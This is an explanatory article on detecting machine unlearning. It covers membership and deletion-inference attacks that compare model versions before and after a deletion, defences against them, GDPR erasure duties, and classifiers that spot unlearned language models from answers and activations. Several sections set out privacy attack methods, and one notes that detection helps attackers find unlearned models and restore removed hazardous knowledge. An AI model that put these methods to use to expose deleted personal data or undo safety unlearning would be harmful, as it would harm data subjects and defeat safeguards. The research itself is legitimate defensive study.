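# Detecting and hiding machine unlearning: how weights and behaviour reveal that a model was made to forget

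## What it means to detect that a model has unlearned something

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to fit a body of data. Deleting a record from the database afterwards doesn't change the weights, so the record still influences the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard case, in which a user leaves a service and asks it to erase her data, and the company must remove both her records and their contribution to the model. Developers also use unlearning to remove the influence of copyrighted text or examples planted by an attacker, and to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

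Unlearning changes a model. Someone who studies the model's weights, internal signals or answers may be able to tell that the developer made it unlearn something, and sometimes what it was. Any measurable difference that can reveal this is an unlearning trace.

### The original, the unlearned and the retrained model

The developer trains the original model on the full dataset, $D$. A deletion request specifies a forget set, $D_f$, and leaves a retain set, $D_r$, on which the model should keep its performance. An unlearning procedure turns the original model into the unlearned model. The usual ideal is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

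Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end in different weights. Retraining therefore gives a distribution of possible models rather than a single model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, defines exact unlearning as requiring the unlearned model to follow the distribution $A(D_r)$, where $A$ is the training algorithm and $D_r$ is the retained data.

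Full retraining meets that standard but takes as much compute as training the model the first time. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) is also exact and takes less compute. It splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With twenty equal shards, one deletion takes roughly a twentieth of the compute of full retraining.

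Approximate methods aim only to come close to the retrained model, either in its weights or in its behaviour. Most work on large language models uses these methods because retraining for every request would cost far too much. Sometimes the retrained model is also hard to define. If the forget set is "hazardous biology", the relevant facts are scattered across so many documents that nobody can list them all and train without them.

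### How approximate methods change a language model

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compare twelve approximate methods and write their common objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model gets worse at everything else. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective does not penalize damage to the model's other abilities, while a large $\lambda$ protects them but may leave the model remembering most of the forget set. The methods differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$.

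**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ that the model assigns to the correct response $y$ given the input $x$. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\ell_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

A logarithm has no lower bound, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. It disturbs the output probabilities, first on the forget set and then everywhere, and often makes the whole model collapse.

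**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) treats each forget example as a response to avoid, and measures progress against a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$\ell_{NPO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Write $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{ref}$. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent direction multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. As the forget text becomes less likely, $r$ shrinks towards zero and the push fades. NPO still disturbs the output probabilities, and Fan and colleagues trace its forgetting to a collapse in the raw scores from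 which the model computes them.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) works inside the network. It takes the hidden states $M_\theta(x)$, the numbers that an intermediate layer passes on to the next, and pulls them towards a random vector $\mathbf{u}$, scaled by a constant $c$:

$$\ell_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right].$$

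It disturbs the internal representation of forget-set text, so that the later layers receive something close to noise.

The damage shows in behaviour too. Fan and colleagues applied these methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open-weight language model, using a benchmark of questions on dangerous biological knowledge. In one example, the NPO and RMU models both chose a wrong multiple-choice option, as intended, but produced nonsense when allowed to answer freely. The two methods did about equally well on general multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on tasks that require a written answer, such as following instructions or solving school maths problems. These tasks are unrelated to the forget set, so an observer might notice the change in behaviour without knowing what the developer removed.

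### Whether it happened, what it removed and whether it worked

Detection covers three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether unlearning happened. The second is what the model forgot, such as a topic, a person or a particular record. The third is whether the unlearning worked, meaning that the targeted material no longer influences the model.

Evidence on one of these questions can be of little use on another. If a model writes fluently about everything except viruses, and writes gibberish about those, that is strong evidence that someone made it unlearn virology but much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Fan and colleagues trained their unlearned models further and found that forgotten knowledge came back. Some of this training used samples from the forget set, which could have taught the material again. But training on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics problems,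 also weakened the forgetting. Mathematics problems do not teach biology, so at least part of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

A model retrained without the deleted data has forgotten it by definition, but examining that model alone reveals no sign that anyone requested a deletion.

Even checks that all test whether unlearning succeeded can disagree. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another, and they warn that a provider could publish only the favourable result.

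### Compared with what?

A trace of unlearning is a difference between the unlearned model and another model, so it depends on which model the observer chooses for comparison. This could be the original model, a retrained model, or a model that has had only an ordinary training update. A toy model small enough to work out by hand shows how much the results of these comparisons can differ.

Suppose a company's model is just the average of its customers' values, which are 2, 4, 6 and 20. The original model is 8. The customer with the 20 asks for deletion, and retraining on the other three gives 4. Suppose also that values always lie between 0 and 20 and that an ordinary update adds one new customer. Such an update could move the average from 8 to anywhere between 6.4 and 10.4.

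| What the company does | New average | Beside the original | Beside the retrained model | Beside an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record exactly | 4 | Different | Identical | Out of range |
| Does nothing | 8 | Identical | Different | In range |
| Ignores the request and adds a customer with value 5 | 7.4 | Different | Different (it should be 4.25) | In range |
| Takes three steps of gradient ascent | −0.74 | Different | Different | Out of range |

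The exact deletion fully meets the usual standard, but anyone who saw both averages and knows that the number of customers fell from four to three can recover the deleted value by computing 4 × 8 − 3 × 4 = 20. The model from the company that ignored the request looks routine. Gradient ascent on the squared error $(\theta - 20)^2$, with a step size of 0.1, moves the average from 8 to 5.6, then 2.72, then −0.74. The steps grow larger, pass the correct answer of 4, and end at a value that no set of customers could produce.

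The formal definition of unlearning in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the distributions of unlearned and retrained models be identical or indistinguishable. A model that meets it can still differ from the original model in its outputs, parameters or gradient updates, and Liu and colleagues identify these differences as a main source of privacy leaks from unlearning. The definition also doesn't compare unlearning with ordinary updates. That comparison matters to anyone who routinely receives new versions of a model and wants to know which ones included a deletion.

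In real networks, randomness in training makes all these comparisons less certain. Wang and colleagues list common measures of how close an unlearned model is to the retrained one, including the straight-line distance between their weights and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Two models retrained on the same data can end far apart, so a tester has to know how much retrained models vary before calling an unlearned model an outlier. Formal guarantees with two parameters, ε and δ, limit how well any test can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one.

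### Who is looking, and what they can see

An observer with white-box access sees the weights, one with grey-box access sees some internal signals, such as hidden states, and one with black-box access sees only the outputs. The number of versions an observer holds can matter just as much. In the toy example, an observer can recover the 20 from two published averages but learns nothing about it from the 4 alone, whatever their access.

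The person who asked for deletion usually has black-box access and mostly wants to know whether the forgetting worked. It helps that they know their own data well, but they have no retrained model to compare with. A regulator can ask for documents and may examine the model, but it will also seldom have a retrained copy unless the developer pays for one.

A rival or an attacker does not know the forget set and wants to find it. They may have saved the model's answers from before the unlearning, and if the developer publishes its weights, they can download both versions and subtract one from the other.

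In federated learning, the central server may also be able to detect unlearning. Participants such as hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send the server only their weight updates. An update that removes a patient's data may look unlike the usual ones. A participant who wants to keep the deletion private has to make the update resemble an ordinary one, for example by penalizing large changes to the weights.

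### The legal duty to erase, and to prove it

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data on six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. There are exceptions, such as for freedom of expression and legal claims. An organisation normally has one month to act, and Articles 5(2) and 24 require it to demonstrate its compliance. Fines for breaching people's data rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

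The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, surveyed how 764 organisations handle such requests. In its discussion of back-up copies, the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) advises organisations to verify that erasure has taken place and to be able to demonstrate it. Good record-keeping makes this possible for a back-up, but doing the same for a model's weights involves every difficulty described above.

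The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main statement on trained models. The Board says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. It also says that membership inference (working out whether a person's data was in the training set) may be possible in realistic scenarios. If a developer processed data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The opinion mentions unlearning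 only as one of several safeguards that a developer may offer.

In July 2026 the Board adopted a non-binding draft on collecting data for AI training, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (EDPB, 2026), and opened it for consultation until 30 October. In Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads the draft as accepting that personal data cannot yet really be deleted from a trained model, and objects that output filters only stop the data from showing. In *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026), the law firm Revera reports that developers should consider unlearning among the necessary safeguards for sensitive data such as health records. These readings are compatible, since developers should attempt unlearning where it helps, but no one should assume that it amounts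 to erasure.

The duty to prove deletion conflicts with the reason for deleting. A trace that shows a regulator that the developer acted can also reveal to an outsider that the data was once in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, anyone who learns that a hospital removed someone from a model of cancer patients learns that the person was a patient. But if the deletion is perfectly hidden, an observer who cannot see the training data cannot distinguish the developer from the company in the toy example that ignored the request.

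Another approach is to look for proof of unlearning in the procedure rather than in the model. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, recommends exact or certified methods for legally significant requests because they leave a defensible record for an audit. But the record belongs to the provider, and the person who asked for deletion has to trust it. The article also cautions that residual patterns may still affect a model's outputs even when it meets the retraining standard, since the remaining data can carry information about the person whose data was deleted.

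## Comparing a model's predictions before and after a deletion

Researchers developed unlearning partly to protect the people whose data it removes. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first to study whether it can expose them instead. The attacker in this study has only black-box access to the versions of a model from before and after the deletion. The attacker already holds a particular record, such as a patient's clinical data, and wants to know whether the model's owner trained on it and then deleted it.

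Ordinary membership inference uses only one version of a model. It exploits overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data, so it works poorly on models that generalise well. An attacker who has the versions from before and after a deletion can also compare their predictions.

### How the attack works

The attacker doesn't know which records the company deleted, so they practise on models of their own. They train a shadow model, an imitation of the original, on part of a dataset that resembles the company's. Then they remove one record, retrain, and repeat this with other records. Chen and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on 5,000 records each and made 100 unlearned versions of every one, though later tests showed that five shadow models worked about as well.

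For each deleted record, the attacker queries the shadow original and the version that lacks the record. Each model returns a list of probabilities, one per class, and the two lists together form a positive example. For the negative examples, the attacker queries the same models with records that neither was trained on.

Next, the attacker turns each pair into features. Suppose a model sorts clinical records into three diagnoses. For a deleted record, it gives (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) before the deletion and (0.30, 0.55, 0.15) after it. The attacker can simply join the two lists and keep all six numbers, or subtract them to get (−0.15, 0.25, −0.10). The straight-line distance between the lists is

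$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.31.$$

A record outside the training data might move only from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.48, 0.33, 0.19), a distance of about 0.04.

Sorting the classes by the original model's confidence before subtracting helps the attacker. The deleted record's lists become (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), and their difference is (0.25, −0.15, −0.10). The first entry is then always the change in confidence for the original model's top prediction, whatever the diagnosis, so the attacker can look for one pattern instead of a separate one for each class. Subtraction worked better on models that generalised well, while joining the lists worked better on overfitted ones, where the raw confidence is already informative.

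Finally, the attacker trains a classifier, such as a random forest, to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. They then query both versions of the company's model with the target record and give the resulting features to this classifier.

### Results from 2020

Chen and colleagues used census records, traffic accidents, Instagram check-ins and small images. In the main experiments, the model's owner deleted one record and retrained from scratch. Each score below is an AUROC, the chance that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

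| Model and data | Training accuracy minus test accuracy | Ordinary membership inference | Before-and-after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census | 0.019 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Decision tree, accidents | 0.021 | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Logistic regression, check-ins | 0.069 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Simple neural network, census | 0.004 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.003 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
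| DenseNet image network, photographs | 0.465 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The largest losses of privacy were in models that generalised well, because the ordinary attack did no better than guessing on them and they had the most privacy to lose. But good generalisation alone did not make a model vulnerable, since the two neural networks with the smallest generalisation gaps leaked almost nothing. Chen and colleagues suspect that decision trees leak so much because removing one record can change the structure of the tree. The models tested were small by today's standards, and one record in 5,000 has far more influence than one document in the training data of a large language model.

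The attack worked less well when the owner deleted several records together. For logistic regression on the check-in data, its score fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 for ten. When the owner deleted ten records and added ten new ones, the attack scored 0.940. This is oddly higher than the score for ten deletions alone, and the paper does not explain why. The attack also weakened against SISA with five shards, probably because averaging the shard models reduces the influence of any one record.

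### Why exact retraining does not prevent the comparison

Even after exact retraining, the difference between the old and new models depends on the deleted record, which is how an observer could recover the 20 from two averages in the toy example. In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) assume ideal retraining and can still identify deleted records and sometimes reconstruct them. They recovered deleted sentences in full from simple language models that predict each word from the one or two before it.

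Two published versions can each be safe on their own and still reveal a deleted record when compared. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an artificial example. Suppose a program holds the record 0110 but publishes a random string, 1011. When the record's owner asks for deletion, the program flips the random string's digits wherever the record has a 1 and publishes the result, 1101. Each string by itself is random and contains no information about the record, but anyone who has both can see that the second and third digits changed, which reveals that the record was 0110. A guarantee against an attacker who can compare versions therefore has to cover all the published versions together.

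Retraining can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Suppose a company publishes the median salary of five employees, who earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand. When the number of employees is even, it uses the lower of the two middle salaries. The median is 40 thousand. If the highest earner asks for deletion, the median becomes 30 thousand, which is another employee's exact salary.

A median reveals somebody's value even without deletions, so the leak may be due to the median rather than the unlearning. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that a program can perform once while protecting everyone's privacy. The program has to answer a batch of questions about the dataset, and the number of dummy records in the data determines which batch. An attacker who owns the dummy records deletes them one by one, and the program answers a new batch each time, until the attacker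 can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The attacker needs far fewer records than the attack exposes. The task is contrived, so ordinary classifiers may not leak this badly, but it shows that even perfect retraining doesn't guarantee privacy in general.

### The people whose data stays in the model

In 2020, Chen and colleagues also tested whether one deletion exposes the retain set. The effect was small, with AUROCs below 0.6. Later studies removed more data and found much larger effects.

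In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is the person who requests the deletion. This person has a legitimate reason to query both versions, namely to check that the deletion worked. They want to know whether some other record is in the retain set or was never in the training data. For a record $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack measures the change in the model's confidence:

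$$\Delta(x,y) = p_{\text{unlearned}}(y|x) - p_{\text{original}}(y|x).$$

An overfitted model has memorised its training data, so its confidence on a retained photograph might stay at 0.99 after the update, while its confidence on a new photograph might fall from 0.70 to 0.45. The attacker uses shadow models to estimate how these changes are distributed for retained and new records. The attacker then rescales each change $\Delta$ with $\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$, fits a bell curve to each group, and assigns the target record to the group whose curve makes its change more likely.

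Xue and colleagues had the attacker request the removal of 5% of the training data, followed by full retraining. They tested two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and SVHN, a set of house-number images. The attack classified 91% and 94% of the records correctly on CIFAR-10 and 82% on SVHN with either network, where guessing gives 50%. Using only the unlearned model's confidence gave 83% and 86% on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on SVHN. Access to the original model therefore added between 8 and 13 percentage points, although much of the leak was detectable from the unlearned model alone.

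They describe this advantage as a gain in mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If $M$ is a record's membership and $s_o$ and $s_u$ are the two models' behaviour on it, the gain over seeing a single model's behaviour $s$ is

$$I(M; s_o, s_u) - I(M; s).$$

According to their theorem, the gain is positive exactly when the change in behaviour is distributed differently for members and non-members. The proof also requires that one model alone does not already reveal the same information.

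It is less clear that deletion causes the leak. After the 5% deletion, one network's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 81% to 67%, a surprisingly large drop for so little missing data. Two training runs on identical data would also tend to agree on memorised photographs and disagree more on new ones. Some of the signal may therefore come from retraining itself, in which case ordinary updates would expose people too. The attacker must also control 5% of the training data, far more than one customer usually contributes, though the attack remained strong at 2.5%.

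Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, combine both kinds of attack. Their method, TC-UMIA, sorts records into forgotten, retained and never in the training data. It uses the probability of the correct label before and after the update, either as two separate numbers or as their difference and sum. These invented values show why it needs both numbers:

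| Record | Before | After | Before minus after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Retained | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 1.95 |
| Never in the training data | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.18 |

The difference separates the forgotten record from the other two but hardly separates the retained record from the one from outside. The sum does separate the retained record from both others, but the forgotten record and the one from outside then look alike.

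Fu and colleagues tested five unlearning methods, mostly with a forget set of 2% of the training data. After full retraining of ResNet-18, an image network, TC-UMIA sorted 80% of records correctly on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), compared with 62% for an adapted version of the 2020 attack. The scores were 59% and 51% on the larger CINIC-10, and 93% and 86% on TinyImageNet, where guessing gives 33%. TC-UMIA also worked on Pythia-70m, a small language model that the team had trained to classify text, with 74% correct on film-review sentences and 64% on news posts. The team did not test text generation or large language models, and they note that membership inference has performed poorly on large language models.

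To isolate the effect on retained data, Fu and colleagues ran an ordinary membership attack separately on the original and retrained models. On CIFAR-10, it identified 80% of retained records from the original model and 93% from the retrained one. TC-UMIA, which uses both models, identified 96%. They attribute the increase after retraining to the model fitting the remaining data more closely once the forget set no longer counts in training. But these percentages ignore false alarms, so an attack that labelled every record as retained would score 100%. With false alarms limited to 5%, TC-UMIA identified 44% of retained records on CIFAR-100 and 13% on CINIC-10.

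Overfitting explains much of the attack's success. The retrained TinyImageNet model, on which the attack did best, classified almost all its training images correctly but only 13% of new ones. When the original and unlearned models both generalised well, TC-UMIA's overall score fell to 38% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on CINIC-10, not far above guessing. The 2020 finding that good generalisation does not protect a deleted record therefore does not extend to retained data.

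### Defences and what they cost

An owner can try to weaken the attack by publishing less of the model's output. Chen and colleagues first tried releasing only the highest probability, but this barely helped, and the attack on logistic regression still scored about 0.95 on the check-in data. Releasing only the predicted label brought the attack close to guessing, because one deletion rarely changes the label. But they warn that an attacker may be able to estimate the hidden probabilities from labels alone by sending many queries. Temperature scaling, which makes a model's probabilities less extreme, lowered the score to between 0.61 and 0.65.

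Their fourth defence was differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result, usually by adding noise during training. The parameter ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. This defence also reduced the attack to guessing. Gao and colleagues distinguish between showing by experiment that a defence stops one attack and proving that it stops all of them. They prove that differential privacy with strong enough parameters prevents deletion inference.

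The protection has a major drawback, which Fu and colleagues measured on a small CIFAR-10 image network with dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

| Defence | Records TC-UMIA sorts correctly | Model's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Label only | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% |
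| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Publishing only labels protects less here than in 2020, perhaps because the owner removes many records at once and the attacker can check each label against the correct one. Dropout looks like the best compromise, but the attack still does much better than guessing. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, differential privacy stopped the attack but reduced the models' accuracy by 33% to 43%. Stopping training early worked better in one case on SVHN, where a network lost about five points of accuracy while the attack fell from 82% to 63%.

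A guarantee that protects only the people who stay is easier to meet. Cohen and colleagues propose that someone who knows the first output and the deleted records should be able to simulate every later output without any more access to the data. An owner can meet this standard for a total by adding noise once, publishing the result, and subtracting each deleted value from the published figure. The remaining people stay protected however many others leave, but anyone who compares the totals before and after a deletion learns the deleted value exactly.

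Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, instead build the attack into the unlearning procedure. The owner trains a rough substitute for the retrained model, $M'_r$, on 20% of the retain set. One step of the procedure moves the unlearned model $M_u$ towards the substitute's outputs on separate data, while also reducing its errors on the retain set. The next step uses an attack classifier $A$ of the 2020 kind and minimises

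$$\left|A\big(M_o(D_f), M_u(D_f)\big) - 0.5\right|,$$

where $M_o$ is the original model and $D_f$ the forget set. The two steps alternate until the losses settle. The attacker's success thus acts as a regulariser, an extra penalty on an unwanted property of the update.

The penalised quantity fell from about 0.5 after retraining to below 0.1 on census data and about 0.2 on images. With 1% of the data deleted, accuracy stayed within two points of the retrained model's, and the procedure ran up to 38 times faster than retraining. But *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that two models with similar accuracy can treat individual records differently.

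The penalty covers only the deleted records. If the attack classifier outputs 0.5 for them but 0.05 for records from outside the training data, an attacker can still separate the two groups by lowering the threshold. The method also trains against only one particular attack. The theorem that Liu and colleagues offer as a privacy guarantee assumes that this attack's average output is already 0.5.

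Liu and colleagues' own results suggest that their method leaves a new trace. Ordinary membership inference labelled about half of the deleted records as members when applied to a retrained model, but almost none when applied to theirs, which they take as a sign of more thorough forgetting. However, a retrained model should respond to deleted records as it does to any other new data, and theirs apparently responds as if they were unusually unfamiliar. An attacker who knows this could look for records that produce that response.

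## Telling an unlearned language model from its original by its answers and activations

The 2020 attack requires a particular record and two versions of a model to compare on it. Someone studying a large language model often has no such record, and may not know what the developer removed, or whether the developer removed anything. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), a different team from the 2020 one, used a small classifier to recognise unlearned language models from their answers to questions unrelated to the forget set. In many of their experiments, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

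Such a detector would help an attacker choose targets. Trying to recover deleted knowledge from every open-weight model would take a lot of work, but an attacker who knows which models have been unlearned can concentrate on those. Fan and colleagues found that further training often brings the forgotten knowledge back.

### The models, the questions and the classifier

The team used four open-weight chat models: Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. They unlearned each model once with RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for forget-set text, and once with NPO, which makes forget-set responses less likely. The forget set came from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

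They then gave the models prompts from three sources. WMDP's questions are close to the forget set. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and UltraChat is a collection of everyday chat requests. The team treats both as unrelated to the forget set, but MMLU's subjects include virology and computer security, so UltraChat is probably the better test of unrelated prompts.

The original and unlearned versions of a model answer the same prompts, and each answer gets a label showing which version produced it. A two-layer neural network then learns to predict the label. One of its two possible inputs is the text of the answer, which a tool called LLM2Vec turns into a fixed-length list of numbers. Using the text requires only black-box access to the model.

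The other input comes from inside the model and requires grey-box access. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes a vector $h$ and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token it could write next:

$$z = W_{\text{out}}\,h.$$

The team recorded the pre-logit activation vector $h$ for every token of an answer and combined the vectors into a single input.

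Activations can reveal a difference between two models that write the same text. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a score of 3.0 and "no" a score of 1.0, while the unlearned model gives them 2.6 and 1.2. If both models always pick the highest-scoring word, both write "yes". But if they have the same output matrix, the activation vectors that produce these scores must differ, so a classifier given those vectors may still tell the models apart.

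### Accuracy from text and from activations

NPO was easy to detect. The benchmark site Wizwand has collected the paper's scores, and its pages *Unlearning Detection on WMDP* and *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat* list 99% to 100% accuracy in detecting NPO from text on all four models. Guessing would give 50%.

RMU was harder to detect from text, and the results varied widely between models. The scores for unrelated questions in this table also appear in Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*.

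| Model unlearned with RMU | Text accuracy, WMDP | Text accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% |

On UltraChat prompts, the classifier distinguished the unlearned model's text from the original's with 87% accuracy for Yi and 68% for LLaMA. When it used activations instead of text, its accuracy on unrelated prompts was mostly above 90%. It was nearly perfect even for Zephyr, whose written answers to MMLU questions had given it almost no sign of unlearning.

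Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The table supports this only weakly, because each model comes from a different family and the effect of size is mixed up with differences in architecture, training data and writing style. The 14-billion-parameter model also scored slightly lower on MMLU than the 8-billion-parameter one. A better test would be to unlearn several sizes of the same model.

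These percentages are for single answers, but an investigator can ask many questions. Suppose the classifier is right about 68% of the answers from either version, roughly its accuracy for LLaMA on UltraChat, and its errors are independent. A majority vote over 101 answers would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. At Zephyr's 54%, the vote would still be wrong nearly a quarter of the time. In practice the errors will not be independent. If the classifier mistakes a model's habitual style for a sign of unlearning, it may make the same mistake on every answer, and asking more questions will not correct it.

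### Why the classifier must train on unrelated questions

The classifier only reached these scores because half of its training examples came from WMDP and half from MMLU. When the team trained it on WMDP questions alone, it did slightly better on WMDP but failed almost completely elsewhere. These are the text results for LLaMA-3.1-8B after RMU:

| Training questions | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
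| WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Half WMDP, half MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |

A classifier trained only on answers about the forget set is right about 50% of the time on unrelated questions, probably because it has learned to rely on the incoherence that unlearned models often show on the forget set. The original and unlearned models both write fluently on unrelated questions, so the classifier labels nearly every answer as coming from the original, which is wrong whenever the answer came from an unlearned model.

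A simplified classifier with two features shows how this happens. Let $g$ measure how garbled an answer is and $t$ measure some slight change in style. The classifier estimates the probability that the model is unlearned as

$$p = \sigma(a\,g + b\,t + c),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training adjusts $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each example changes $b$ in proportion to $(y - p)\,t$, where $y$ is 1 for an unlearned model and 0 for an original. On WMDP questions, $g$ separates the two versions so well that $p$ soon comes close to $y$. The error $y - p$ almost vanishes, and $b$ stops changing before the classifier has learned much about style. On MMLU questions $g$ is close to zero for both versions, so the error stays large until $b$ grows. Adding these questions to the training data therefore forces the classifier to learn the slighter signal.

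That signal should be weaker on topics further from the forget set. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads and found that it declines with distance in meaning from the forget set. LLaMA's scores of 93%, 79% and 68% fit this pattern. Yi's do not quite fit, since its unlearning was as easy to detect on MMLU questions as on WMDP questions.

Mixed training also affects how much the detector's builder must know. The builder needs examples of unlearned models, and in these experiments also used questions about the topic those models had forgotten. Someone using the finished detector needs no questions about that topic.

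### Locating the trace inside the network

To find out what the classifier was detecting, the team used singular value decomposition (SVD) to look for a shift in the activations. SVD is a standard way to find the main directions in which data varies. The analysis has four steps.

1. Collect the activation vectors from one layer while the models answer unrelated questions, and make each vector a row of a matrix $H$.
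2. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average vector $\mu$ from every row. This gives $\tilde H$.
3. Decompose the centred matrix as $\tilde H = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors. The first of them, $v_1$, is the direction along which the activations vary most.
4. Project each activation onto that direction by computing $(h_i - \mu)\cdot v_1$. Then plot the resulting numbers separately for the original and unlearned models, and see whether the two distributions differ.

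Suppose each activation has only two coordinates. The original model produces (1, 3) and (1, 1), and the unlearned model produces (7, 3) and (7, 1). The average is (4, 2), so the centred vectors are (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). They vary most along the first coordinate, so $v_1 = (1, 0)$. The original model's projections onto $v_1$ are both −3 and the unlearned model's are both 3, so the shift is obvious. Along the second direction, each model's projections are 1 and −1, so the distributions are identical.

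Chen and colleagues apply this to Yi-34B in the figures from their conference presentation. After NPO, the final layer's activations shift along $v_1$. After RMU they do not, but a clear shift appears in layer 13, in the output of the down-projection, a matrix at the end of the layer's feed-forward block. They found similar shifts in layers 14 and 15, and in layer 7 of Zephyr.

The difference follows from how the two methods work. The NPO loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to whole responses, so reducing it changes the final scores, and the corrections pass back from there through the whole network. The RMU loss depends on the hidden states at one intermediate layer, and RMU changes weights only in a few layers around it. Its retain loss also keeps the hidden states for ordinary text close to their old values, so the shift on unrelated questions starts out small.

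Later layers can obscure the shift that RMU causes in a model's activations. In these networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final layer receives the rescaled total. If RMU shifts a total of size 5 by 1 unit, the total changes by 20%. If later layers then bring the total to 50 without amplifying the shift, that unit is only 2% of it. This account is rough because the shift also changes what the later layers add.

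Yet the classifier detects RMU from the final layer's activations, where $v_1$ shows no trace of it. To explain this, Chen and colleagues argue that the trace spreads nonlinearly and ends up on a low-dimensional curved surface. As evidence, they use supervised UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map of the activations, in which the original and unlearned models' activations form separate groups.

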